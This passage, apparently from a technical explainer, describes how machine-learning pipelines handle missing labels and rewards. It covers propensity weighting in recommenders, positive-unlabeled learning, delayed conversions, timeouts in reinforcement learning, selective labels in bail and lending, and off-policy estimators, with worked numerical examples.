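Filling in a low value also makes estimates worse when dissatisfied people are more likely to respond. In the earlier example of two chatbot styles, most of style A's voters were dissatisfied, but most of its silent users were satisfied. The right value for a blank depends on who stays silent, so a method that works for films may fail for chatbots.

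### Weighting the recorded ratings

Inverse propensity weighting reweights the recorded ratings and leaves the missing ones blank. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues used it to both test and train recommenders in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016).

They began with a simulation in which they knew every rating. They took 100,000 MovieLens ratings, used a model to fill in the missing ones, and adjusted the result to a realistic mix of stars. Then they revealed 5% of the ratings. Four- and five-star ratings were the most likely to be revealed, and each star below four cut that chance by three quarters.

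Two flawed predictors in the test copied the true ratings, except that one changed some ones to fives and the other changed the same number of fours to fives. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. Averaging over the revealed ratings alone gave errors of 0.011 and 0.173. This made the worse predictor look far better, because the revealed ratings included few of the one-star films it got wrong. Weighting recovered both true errors.

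Schnabel and colleagues divided each recorded rating's contribution to the loss by its estimated propensity. They tested this method on two real datasets that include ratings of random items, the Yahoo! data and one they collected themselves. For the second, they asked 290 paid online workers to shop for a coat in a simulated store with 300 coats. Each worker rated 24 coats they had looked at, which became the training data, and 16 random coats, which became the test data. The table gives the mean squared error on the random items.

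| Training method | Yahoo! songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ratings, weighted by inverse propensity | 0.989 | 1.093 |
| Recorded ratings, unweighted | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Joint model of ratings and missingness | 2.175 | 1.214 |

Weighting cut the squared error by 48% for songs but only 9% for coats. The way the researchers estimated the propensities may explain part of the difference. For songs, they set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700 of them, and calculated

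propensity of an r-star rating = (share of r-star ratings among volunteered ratings × overall share of ratings recorded) / share of r-star ratings among random songs.

This method lets the propensity depend on the rating itself. The coat propensities depended only on recorded features, such as the worker's age group and the coat's colour, and weights based on features can leave much of the bias in place. The coat dataset was also far smaller, and workers had to rate a fixed number of coats, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the two methods.

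Weighting is not always the best way to use a random sample. Schnabel and colleagues note that an earlier model that explicitly modeled missingness had a slightly smaller average absolute error on the Yahoo! data, 0.770 stars compared with 0.810 for weighting.

In the simulation, weighting still worked better than not weighting when the propensities were estimated from very little random data. But the simulated propensities depended only on the star value, as the estimation formula assumes. Real propensities also depend on what the system showed and on other things that nobody recorded. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, lists estimating propensities in such complex cases as an open problem.

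### Counting unclicked items as weak negatives

Many services have no ratings, only records of what people watched, bought or clicked, so dropping the items without a record would leave no negative examples.

Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, a 2008 paper, kept the blanks as negatives but gave them little weight. They worked with a television service, where r is the number of times a user watched a show. The label p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The model describes each user by a list of numbers x and each show by a list of numbers y, and predicts p by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, written x·y. Training minimizes

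sum over all users and shows of c × (p − x·y)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all numbers in the lists).

The second term discourages extreme values. The confidence weight c is

c = 1 + αr.

The researchers found that α = 40 worked well. With that value, a show the user never watched has a weight of 1, and a show the user watched once has a weight of 41. For the television data they used a logarithmic version of the weight, because some set-top boxes recorded the same program for hours every day.

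The model was trained on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes and ranked some 17,000 programs for each user. The test measured how high it had ranked the programs each user watched the next week, leaving out any they had already seen. A position of 0% is the top of the list, and a random ranking would average 50%.

| Method | Average position of watched programs |
|---|---|
| Same list for everyone, most popular first | 16.5% |
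| Model predicting the viewing counts, with 0 for unwatched | 13.4% |
| Model predicting watched or unwatched, equal weights | 10.5% |
| Model predicting watched or unwatched, confidence weights | 8.6% |

The models in the last three rows use 100 numbers to represent each user and 100 to represent each program. Treating an unwatched program as a certain zero was useful, but treating that zero as uncertain worked better.

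However, the test measures how well the model predicts viewing, not whether users would have liked the programs they didn't watch. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender is instead supposed to point people to things they wouldn't have found on their own. They also point out that giving every blank the same weight is a simplification that saves computing time. A viewer may have skipped a program out of dislike, or because it was on an unusual channel or aired at the same time as a favourite, and these cases deserve different weights.

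### Positive-unlabeled learning

Positive-unlabeled learning treats the unclicked items as a mixture of liked and disliked ones and tries to work out the proportions. The simplest version, due to Charles Elkan and Keith Noto, assumes that every liked item has the same chance k of receiving a click. If nobody clicks on items they dislike, then

chance of a click = k × chance that the user likes the item.

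This leads to a correction in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to tell clicked items from unclicked ones. Its output estimates the chance of a click.
2. Run it on some clicked items that were not in the training data. The user liked all of these, so if the features make that obvious, the output for each should be close to k. The average is the estimate of k.
3. Divide the classifier's output for any other item by k.

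Suppose the average in step 2 is 0.10 and the classifier gives a new song 0.06. The corrected chance that the user likes the song is 60%, although 0.06 taken literally looks like a clear rejection. If the features leave real doubt about which items people like, the average in step 2 will be below k, and the corrected chances will be too high.

A second version corrects the loss instead of the output. Let π be the share of all items that the user likes. The average loss from labeling every item "disliked" mixes the loss on disliked items with the loss on liked ones. The known liked items show how large the liked part is, so the algorithm can subtract it:

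total loss = π × (loss on known liked items, labeled "liked") + [loss on all items, labeled "disliked" − π × (loss on known liked items, labeled "disliked")].

The bracket estimates the loss on disliked items even though nobody has identified any, but a flexible model can make this estimate negative by memorizing the known liked items. Suppose π is 0.3 and labeling all items "disliked" gives an average loss of 0.40. If the model becomes so sure of the known liked items that labeling them "disliked" gives an average loss of 2.0, the bracket is 0.40 − 0.3 × 2.0 = −0.20. A real loss can't be negative, so at this point the model is lowering its measured loss without getting any better at recognizing disliked items. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo et al., 2017) prevents this by replacing the bracket with zero whenever it is negative.

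The algorithm needs a value for π, which a log of clicks doesn't supply. Both versions also assume that the clicked items are a fair sample of all the items people like.

### Popular items are seen more often

That assumption fails when some items reach far more people than others. Suppose a music service has a hit song that 30% of users would like and an obscure song that 60% would like. Whatever their tastes, 80% of users hear the hit and 10% hear the obscure song. Everyone who hears a song and likes it clicks on it.

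| | Hit | Obscure song |
|---|---|---|
| Users who would like it | 30% | 60% |
| Users who hear it | 80% | 10% |
| Users who click | 24% | 6% |
| Share of non-clickers who would like it | 8% | 57% |
| Best score with weights of 41 for clicks and 1 for blanks | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Click rate divided by the share who hear it | 30% | 60% |

A missing click on the hit is strong evidence of dislike, because most people heard the song and only 8% of those who didn't click would have liked it. A missing click on the obscure song is very weak evidence, because most of the people who didn't click would have liked it if they had heard it.

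The correction with a constant k doesn't help, because dividing both click rates by the same number still leaves the hit's rate four times as high. Confidence weights don't fix the ranking either. If a share q of users click and each click has a weight of 41, the score that minimizes the weighted squared error is 41q / (41q + 1 − q), which always rises with q. The weights improved the television recommender by changing which errors a model with limited capacity reduces most, but popular items keep their advantage. If the service then recommends the highest-scoring songs, more people will hear the hit and the gap in clicks will grow.

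Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, built their method around this problem. In their model,

chance of a click = θ × γ,

where θ is the chance that the user is exposed to the item and γ is the chance that the user likes it. They prove that the weighted loss of Hu and colleagues is generally biased. To guarantee an unbiased loss, θ would have to equal both 1 and 1 divided by the weight on clicks for every user and item, which could happen only if everyone saw everything and clicks had no extra weight.

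Saito and colleagues also examine exposure matrix factorization, which estimates which items each user probably saw and gives those cases more weight, since an unclicked hit song is better evidence of dislike than an unclicked obscure one. This weighting makes the method concentrate on popular items and predict poorly for rare ones. They prove that its loss is biased too.

Their alternative is a form of inverse propensity weighting. If Y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the average of Y/θ is γ, so an unbiased loss for each user and item is

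(Y/θ) × loss if the user likes it + (1 − Y/θ) × loss if the user dislikes it.

When a user clicks the obscure song, which has θ = 0.1, the loss gives "likes" a weight of 10 and "dislikes" a weight of −9. The negative weight makes up for the users who would have liked the song but never heard it, and whom the loss counted as dislikes. Because weights this large make training noisy, Saito and colleagues also propose a version that caps them. In their experiments on partly simulated and real data, the method did much better than the earlier ones, particularly for rarely seen items.

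The method needs θ, which can't be worked out from clicks alone. A song could have a 6% click rate because 60% of users like it and 10% hear it, or because 10% like it and 60% hear it. A service can narrow this down by recording what it showed each user, although users may not notice everything on the screen. Wang and colleagues see the same problem in using standard positive-unlabeled methods for chatbots, because these methods often assume that every unlabeled response is equally likely to be a good one.

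### False negatives in search training

Search engines have a version of this problem in which the system itself picks out the unlabeled items that are most likely to be mislabeled. A dense retriever is a model that turns questions and passages of text into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers best match the question's. Training one requires passages that answer a question and passages that don't, called negatives. Annotators usually mark only a few good passages per question, so developers take the negatives from the passages left unmarked.

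A random unmarked passage is almost certainly irrelevant, so it is a safe negative, but it is too easy to teach the model much. Developers therefore prefer hard negatives, which are unmarked passages that an existing retriever ranks near the top, but these are also the most likely to answer the question. *RocketQA* (2020), which introduced a method for training dense retrievers, examined top-ranked passages without a positive label and found that about 70% were correct or highly relevant. A retriever trained on such negatives learns to rank good answers lower.

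The 70% figure applies only to passages at the top of the ranking, and the share among all unmarked passages must be far lower. Whether an unmarked passage is a reasonable negative depends heavily on how the developer selected it.

*RocketQA* filters its negatives with a cross-encoder, a slower and more accurate model that processes the question and the passage together. It keeps a top-ranked passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder classifies it as irrelevant with high confidence, which improved the retriever. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes another approach, SimANS, which avoids the top of the ranking and samples passages of moderate similarity to the question. These passages are less likely to be unmarked answers, and SimANS's developers also found them more informative for training. Filtering depends on the quality of the cross-encoder,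 which may judge some of the same good answers irrelevant if it was trained on the same incomplete labels.

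## When does "no outcome yet" become "no"?

Some missing labels would arrive if the pipeline waited longer. A customer who clicked on an ad this morning may buy something tomorrow, but a pipeline that builds its training data tonight will find no purchase on record. The click is censored, meaning that we know only that no purchase has happened so far. Dropping the click discards that information, while counting it as a "no" treats the customer as someone who will never buy.

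### What an unfinished case can still contribute

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. It began with the study of events such as deaths and mechanical failures (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018, *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*). Its two basic quantities are the survival function, which is the probability that the event hasn't happened by time t, and the hazard, which is the rate at which the event happens at time t among cases where it hasn't happened yet.

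Suppose a factory starts 100 pumps on the same day and wants to know how long they last. After 12 months, 39 have failed, at an average age of 5.5 months, and 61 are still running. Together the pumps have run for 39 × 5.5 + 61 × 12 = 946.5 months.

| What the analyst does with the 61 running pumps | Calculation | Estimated average life |
|---|---|---|
| Discards them | Average age of the 39 failed pumps | 5.5 months |
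| Counts them as failing at 12 months | 946.5 / 100 | 9.5 months |
| Uses the fact that they lasted 12 months | 946.5 / 39 | 24 months |

Discarding the running pumps keeps only those that broke early. Counting them as failures caps every pump's life at 12 months. The last row comes from a likelihood. If the hazard is a constant λ, a pump that failed at age d contributes λe^(−λd), and a pump still running at age e contributes its probability of lasting that long, e^(−λe). Multiplying all 100 contributions gives

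λ^39 × e^(−946.5λ),

which is largest at λ = 39/946.5, or one failure per 24 months of running.

The estimate assumes that pumps don't start to wear out in their second year, which nobody has observed. If they do, 24 months is too long. It also assumes that observation ends for reasons unrelated to a pump's condition. If mechanics remove pumps that have started to rattle and log them as "still running", the estimate will again be too long.

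### Purchases that arrive weeks after the click

All pumps fail eventually, but most people who click on an ad never buy anything. If a click hasn't led to a purchase, the user may still buy later or may never buy. Advertisers call a purchase, or any other action they want from the user, a conversion. Chapelle (2014) notes in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* that a conversion can come up to a month after the user saw the ad.

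Chapelle's method trains two models together. One predicts p, the chance that the user will ever convert. The other predicts λ, the rate at which eventual buyers convert, so that their average delay is 1/λ. Both depend on features of the user and the ad. A click that converted after a delay d contributes

p × λe^(−λd)

to the likelihood. A click that hasn't converted after a time e contributes

(1 − p) + p × e^(−λe).

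The first term of this sum covers users who will never convert, and the second covers those who will but haven't yet. If p is 10% and the average delay is 10 days, a user who hasn't converted after two days has an 8.3% chance of converting later. After 10 days the chance is 3.9%, and after 30 days it is 0.6%.

When an unconverted click is brand new, e is zero and the sum equals 1 whatever p is, so the click has no effect on training, as if it had been dropped. As e grows, the sum approaches 1 − p, the value an ordinary classifier uses for a negative, so the click gradually becomes an implicit negative. The chance that a positive has its label is 1 − exp(−λe), which rises with the age of the click, whereas the positive-unlabeled method in the previous section used a constant chance k.

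The method has trouble when all the clicks are recent. In the first days, the share of clicks that have converted is roughly p × λ × e, so a 10% conversion rate with an average delay of 10 days looks almost the same as a 20% rate with an average delay of 20 days. This may partly explain why Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, found that the method often failed to converge in the first two weeks of a two-month record of clicks. It also took an average of 2,546 seconds to fit, compared with 5 seconds for a naive model that treated "not yet" as "no".

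Safari and colleagues instead fit the naive model and then correct its predictions for the share of conversions expected to have arrived by now. In the simplest case, if the naive model predicts 6% for clicks that are 10 days old, and 60% of conversions arrive within 10 days, the corrected rate is 6% / 0.6 = 10%. The method took 121 seconds and predicted conversions better than either the naive model or Chapelle's model.

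Chapelle's formula also assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution. Yoshikawa and Imai point out that real delays are often periodic, in patterns that vary from case to case. Their version learns the shape of the hazard from the data and predicted conversions better than the exponential version on a real dataset. But even a more flexible curve provides no information about delays longer than any in the record.

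### Counting every ad as ignored until someone clicks

Waiting for labels delays model updates, which can also be harmful. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019) worked on Twitter's video ads, where campaigns changed so quickly that even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do serious damage. Twitter therefore added each ad to the training data as a negative as soon as it was shown. If the user clicked later, the pipeline added a second copy labeled positive and kept the first.

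Suppose Twitter shows an ad 100 times and 50 users click. The training data then contain 100 negatives and 50 positives, and the model learns a click rate of 50/150, or 0.33, although the true rate is 0.5. In general, a true rate p becomes

b = p / (1 + p),

and solving for p gives the correction

p = b / (1 − b).

Putting 0.33 into the second formula returns 0.5. The correction needs no model of the delay, because each click cancels its false negative however late the click arrives. But it assumes that the clicks arrive eventually, so the estimated rate for a very new ad will still be too low.

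The distortion never changes the order of two ads by click probability, since b always rises with p. But when advertisers pay per click, the expected revenue from showing an ad is the price of a click times the probability of getting one, so a company choosing among ads needs the actual probabilities.

A second version makes the correction during training. It multiplies the loss on each negative by 1 − f, where f is the model's current prediction, and leaves the loss on positives unchanged. At the correct prediction of 0.5, the 100 negatives have a total weight of 50, which balances the 50 positives. The main experiments also multiplied both weights by 1 + f, which doesn't change their ratio.

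Ktena and colleagues compared four methods for a week, each on 1% of live traffic. The table's second column shows how much better each method's predictions were than always guessing the average click rate. The last two columns are scaled so that the uncorrected method equals 100.

| Training method | Improvement over guessing the average | Revenue per 1,000 ad requests | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
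| No correction | 7.7% | 100 | 100 |
| Positive-unlabeled loss | 12.3% | 137 | 119 |
| Weights during training | 13.4% | 155 | 123 |
| Correction after training | 13.4% | 154 | 123 |

The positive-unlabeled model's training broke down within two days, and its figures come from before that point. It used the unbounded loss described in the previous section, which can fall below zero. Ktena and colleagues didn't include Chapelle's method in the live test. On Twitter's stored data, that method had beaten the uncorrected loss but trailed the two new corrections, and it would have required Twitter to store repeated snapshots of every unclicked ad.

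The experiment ignored advertisers' budgets, so the revenue gain might be smaller in normal operation, where successful campaigns run out of money. The size of the gain is also a little puzzling, because at a true click rate of 1%, the uncorrected model should learn 0.99%, which is a tiny error. Either click rates were high for the ads that mattered most, or the corrections helped in some way that the formula doesn't capture.

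A separate test on stored data measured the effect of waiting before labeling each ad. With an ordinary loss, predictions were 8.0% better than guessing the average with a one-hour wait and 11.2% better with a nine-hour wait. The weighted loss reached 11.5% with no wait. Most of the benefit therefore came from correct labels, and the weighted loss provided that benefit without delaying the data by nine hours.

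### A ten-second deadline for code suggestions

Software that trains on user behaviour often sets a deadline, after which it records a missing response as a "no". The developers of RLinf, a reinforcement learning system, built a coding assistant that learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), the plugin reports a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds.

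The rule gives the same label to typing something else and to doing nothing for 10 seconds. A person who types something else has probably decided against the suggestion, but one who has done nothing may still be reading it or may have turned to answer a colleague, so that case is censored.

The deadline is most likely to undercount acceptances of suggestions that take a long time to read. Suppose users want 40% of short suggestions and accept 95% of those within 10 seconds. They want 60% of long suggestions but accept only half of those in time. The logged acceptance rates will be 38% for short suggestions and 30% for long ones, so training on the log would favour short suggestions even though users want a larger share of the long ones. A longer deadline would reduce the error. Recording the time of each response and treating a timeout as "no answer after 10 seconds" would also reduce it,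 and Chapelle's likelihood can use that information.

There is no evidence yet of how much damage the rule does in practice. RLinf did not have enough real users for its reported training run, so another language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. The average test score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, but users' silence did not affect that result.

### When the clock ends a training episode

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with time limits. An agent, such as a simulated robot learning to walk, usually trains in episodes. An episode may end because the robot falls over, or because the software resets it after a fixed number of steps. The robot can't earn any more rewards after a fall, but it could have kept walking if the software hadn't reset it, so the rewards it would have earned are missing.

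Many algorithms learn a value V(s) for each situation s, meaning the total future reward the agent can expect from there. They multiply a reward that comes k steps later by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of V(s) toward a target made from the reward r and the next situation s′:

- target = r, if the episode has really ended;
- target = r + γV(s′), if it could have continued.

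Bootstrapping means using the estimate V(s′) in place of rewards the agent hasn't collected yet. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common mistake of using the first target at a timeout, which sets all the missing future rewards to zero.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright, never falls, and has γ = 0.99. The true value of its situation is

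1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

At a timeout, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the software codes the timeout as a real ending, the target is 1.

The error doesn't stay in the last step. If every moment looks the same to the robot and episodes last 100 steps, one update in 100 has a target of 1 and the other 99 have a target of 1 + 0.99V. The estimate settles where V equals the average of these targets:

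V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V,

which gives a value of about 50, half the true one. In effect, the robot learns as though it had a 1% chance of dying at every step.

An agent that treats timeouts as endings undervalues distant rewards. Pardo and colleagues showed this on a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move subtracted a point, and episodes ended after three steps. An agent that treated timeouts as endings learned to walk to the closer goal. With the second target at timeouts, it learned to walk to the 50-point goal from everywhere, which is the best policy when there is no real time limit.

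The correction also helped simulated robots. A one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker trained in episodes of 300 steps and were tested for up to a million. Agents that bootstrapped at timeouts did much better than agents that didn't, even some that had trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. A corrected hopper trained on only 200-step episodes could keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach only one target. In a 1,000-step test, the corrected agent reached far more targets than the uncorrected one.

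Miscoded timeouts also cause problems for the many algorithms that store past steps in a buffer and train on them repeatedly. Where timeouts occur depends on how the agent was behaving at the time, so old timeouts become misleading as the agent improves. On a grid task from earlier research, performance fell quickly as the buffer grew, but buffer size made almost no difference once the agent bootstrapped at timeouts.

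A time limit can also be part of the task itself. If a robot's score is the distance it covers in exactly 300 steps, it can earn nothing afterwards, so r is the correct final target. The agent then needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues found that a hopper with this information learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which adds distance in a 300-step task but doesn't help it learn to walk.

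Bootstrapping fills a gap with a prediction from V, so it is only as accurate as V. That prediction may be badly wrong if the agent has rarely visited situations like the one where time ran out. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied positions so that the agent also experiences later stages. A language model's answer that reaches its length limit is a related case, although the whole answer often gets a single score, with no later steps to predict from.

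OpenAI Gym, for years the usual interface between agents and simulated environments, made the mistake easy because it didn't clearly separate real endings from timeouts. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* that its successor returns two flags, "terminated" for a real ending and "truncated" for a timeout. In their example of a car race, a driver may cross the finish line on course for a crash if the finish is a termination, because nothing after the line counts. If it is a truncation, the driver learns to finish in a way that would allow more laps.

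*Jaxnasium* (2026) makes the same distinction by returning both flags, as does the older library Gymnax from version 1.0. The flags alone are not enough, because fast training software restarts an environment as soon as an episode ends and returns an observation from the next episode. An algorithm that calculated V(s′) from that observation would value the wrong state. *Jaxnasium* therefore stores the last observation of the old episode separately.

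### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

Some outcomes stay missing no matter how long you wait. A judge who jails a defendant before trial will never learn whether that person would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this example for data in which someone's earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed.

A wrong default value can do a lot of harm. Suppose a court database has a column for missed court dates that starts at 0. Jailed defendants can't miss a date, so their entries stay at 0. A model trained on that column would predict that the defendants judges consider most dangerous are the safest to release. Dropping the jailed defendants avoids this error but leaves a subtler bias. Judges see things that the file doesn't record, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If two defendants have identical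 files and the judge released only one, that one was probably safer. A model trained only on released defendants will therefore tend to underestimate the risk of those who were jailed.

The missing outcomes also make it hard to test whether an algorithm would decide better than a judge. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. The analyst uses the algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If eight of those 10 missed their date, the algorithm would have released 80 people, of whom 10 missed theirs, compared with the strict judge's 14. All the outcomes in this comparison are known, but the method can't test a policy that would release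 anyone the lenient judge jailed.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is a large study of bail that used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In its simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These results are less certain where the algorithm would release defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, because they depend on assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved. Judges may also care about things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as whether a crime is violent.

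Lending has the same asymmetry. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a small-loans company whose officers decided on applications. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that a model would have refused, but there were no records for loans the model would have approved and an officer had refused, because those loans were never made.

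D'Amour's article explains a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for determining exactly what can be learned from such data. Some comparisons are possible despite the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to officers working alone and 1,000 to officers with AI advice. Each group of officers approves 700 loans, and 70 of the first group's borrowers default, compared with 50 of the second's. Because the assignment was random, both groups should include about the same number of applicants who would default if given a loan. That number is unknown, but it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's results from the other's. The officers with AI advice approved 20 fewer bad loans and 20 more good ones.

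An AI system that would decide alone but has never done so is harder to judge. The analyst can only calculate a range for the difference between its error rate and the officers', as with the worst-case bounds on approval rates. The width of the range depends on the share of applicants whom officers refused and the AI would accept. If that share is 15%, and a bad loan counts as much as a wrongly refused good one, the range is 0.30 wide, running from the case where all of those applicants would default to the case where they would all repay. D'Amour notes that combining data from two groups of officers gives a narrower range than comparing the AI with only the more lenient group, as the earlier heuristic did.

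A lender could narrow the range further by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting some extra defaults. A court can't easily do the same with defendants it considers dangerous, so researchers have to rely on existing differences between judges.

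## What does a reward of zero teach a reinforcement learner?

A reinforcement learning algorithm treats a zero recorded in place of a missing reward like any other reward, so its effect depends on the other rewards in the data. If those run from 1 to 5, zero is the worst result, and training steers the policy away from whatever received it. Training steers the policy toward the zero-reward behavior if the other rewards run from −5 to −1, because zero is then the best result.

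Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but only if the constant is added to the blanks too. If a pipeline adds 5 to the recorded rewards and leaves the blanks at zero, the blanks become worse by comparison.

### Logged decisions

Companies often train a new policy on the records of an old one. For each user, the log holds the action the old policy took, the probability with which it took it, and the result. The results of all other actions are missing. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, describe a serious problem with the usual way of learning from such logs. They record results as losses, so lower is better, and the usual estimate of a new policy's loss is a form of inverse propensity weighting:

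(1/n) × the sum of weight × recorded loss,

where

weight = new policy's probability of the logged action / old policy's probability of it.

If the new policy would never have taken the logged action, the weight is zero and the entry adds nothing to the sum. In effect, the formula gives the unlogged action a loss of zero. These zeros cause no error on average for a policy chosen before anyone looks at the log, because the larger weights on matching entries make up for them. But training compares many policies on the same log, and it can pick one that scores well only because of which entries it matches.

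Suppose the old policy flipped a fair coin between actions A and B, so every matching entry has a weight of 2. A always causes a loss of 1 and B a loss of 2, so the best policy always picks A. In a log of four users, the coin gave A to users 1 and 3, and B to users 2 and 4. The table compares four new policies before and after subtracting 3 from every loss.

| New policy | True loss | Estimated loss | True loss, minus 3 | Estimated loss, minus 3 |
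|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Always B | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Opposite of the log | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Same as the log | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | −3 |

Training fails to find the best policy in both cases. With the original losses, it picks the policy that does the opposite of the log for every user. After the subtraction, which doesn't affect whether A is better than B, it picks the policy that copies the log.

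Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. It gets worse as the number of possible actions grows, because each logged action then has a smaller probability and a larger weight. In their example, no action has a loss below −2, but with 1,000 equally likely actions the estimate can fall to −1,000.

Their remedy, the self-normalized estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of entries:

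sum of (weight × recorded loss) / sum of weights.

For any policy fixed in advance, the average weight should be close to 1. In the example it is 2 for the policy that copies the log and 0 for the policy that does the opposite, which shows that both estimates are unreliable. Dividing the total weighted loss by the sum of the weights gives the true loss, 1.5, for the first policy and no estimate for the second, because the log contains none of its choices. This estimate is a weighted average of recorded losses, so it can't fall outside their range, and adding a constant to the losses adds the same constant to every estimate.

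A flexible policy can still overfit in the ordinary way. A policy that matches only user 1's entry has an estimated loss of 1, the same as always picking A, even though it may choose badly for everyone else. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore also penalize estimates with high variance.

The experiments tested the method on datasets where each item can have several correct labels. A weak model chose labels for the training items, and the log recorded only how many it got wrong. The table gives the results for the TMC dataset, which has 22 possible labels per item.

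| Estimator and sign of the losses | Average weight of the learned policy | Wrong labels per test item |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, losses shifted to be positive | 0.000 | 17.305 |
| Ordinary, losses shifted to be negative | 2.802 | 2.152 |
| Self-normalized, positive | 0.941 | 2.079 |
| Self-normalized, negative | 0.938 | 2.072 |

Random guessing would get 11 labels wrong, so the first policy did much worse than chance. Its average weight was zero, which means it gave almost no probability to anything in the log. Shifting the losses the other way produced a policy that favoured the logged choices too strongly, but it got only 3.4 labels wrong, probably because the weak model was already fairly good. Without the variance penalty, the self-normalized version got 3.6 wrong.

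Engineers can also choose the default value for unlogged actions directly. If β is any constant, the estimate

β + the average of weight × (reward − β)

gives each entry that doesn't match a contribution of β instead of zero. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that self-normalizing has almost the same effect in a large log as setting β to the new policy's own average reward. That is a sensible value but usually not the best one. The β that minimizes the variance is

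β* = covariance of weight and weight × reward / variance of weight,

and with a large log its error is never larger than that of self-normalizing. The difference is negligible when the new policy resembles the old one and can be large when it doesn't. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalizing a convenient default for very small logs.

Self-normalizing can fail when actions are continuous and the new policy can choose actions outside the range the old one tried. According to *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), the average weight then no longer has to be 1. The policy can raise its estimated reward by moving away from the logged data, which shrinks the denominator.

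### Rewards after an episode ends

Zeros also enter reinforcement learning at the end of an episode. In imitation learning, an agent is given an expert's demonstrations but no rewards. One family of methods trains a second model, the discriminator, to estimate D, the probability that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent receives a higher reward for steps with a higher D.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined how these methods turn D into a reward. Two common formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. The agent receives no reward after the episode ends, which amounts to a reward of zero for every later step. These endings are real, unlike the timeouts in the previous section, but the zero still causes trouble because the discriminator's rewards have no natural scale and nobody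 has decided how much being finished should be worth.

Their example has three positions: 1, 2 and a goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 to the goal. Suppose the agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Moves from 1 to 2 make up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2 for them. Moves to the goal make up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never moves back, so D is 0 for that step. With logarithms to base 10, the formula −log(1 − D) gives rewards of 0.301, 0.477 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

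- expert's route: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77
- route with a detour: 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06.

The detour earns more, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the backward step as unlike the expert's behavior. The lowest reward the discriminator can give that step is zero, and the agent then collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 a second time. The agent loses only about 0.01 in reward by reaching the goal later.

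With log D, every step gives a negative reward and ending the episode avoids further penalties, so an agent that should stay upright as long as possible may learn to fall over quickly. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give rewards of either sign. But early in training the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

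Kostrikov and colleagues showed how strong this effect is by fixing D at 0.5 for every step, so that the reward contained no information about the expert's demonstrations. A simulated one-legged hopper trained with the positive formula still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The task mostly requires staying upright, and a constant positive reward followed by zero is enough to teach that. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned from the expert.

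The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations recorded using a virtual reality headset, the agent completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour.

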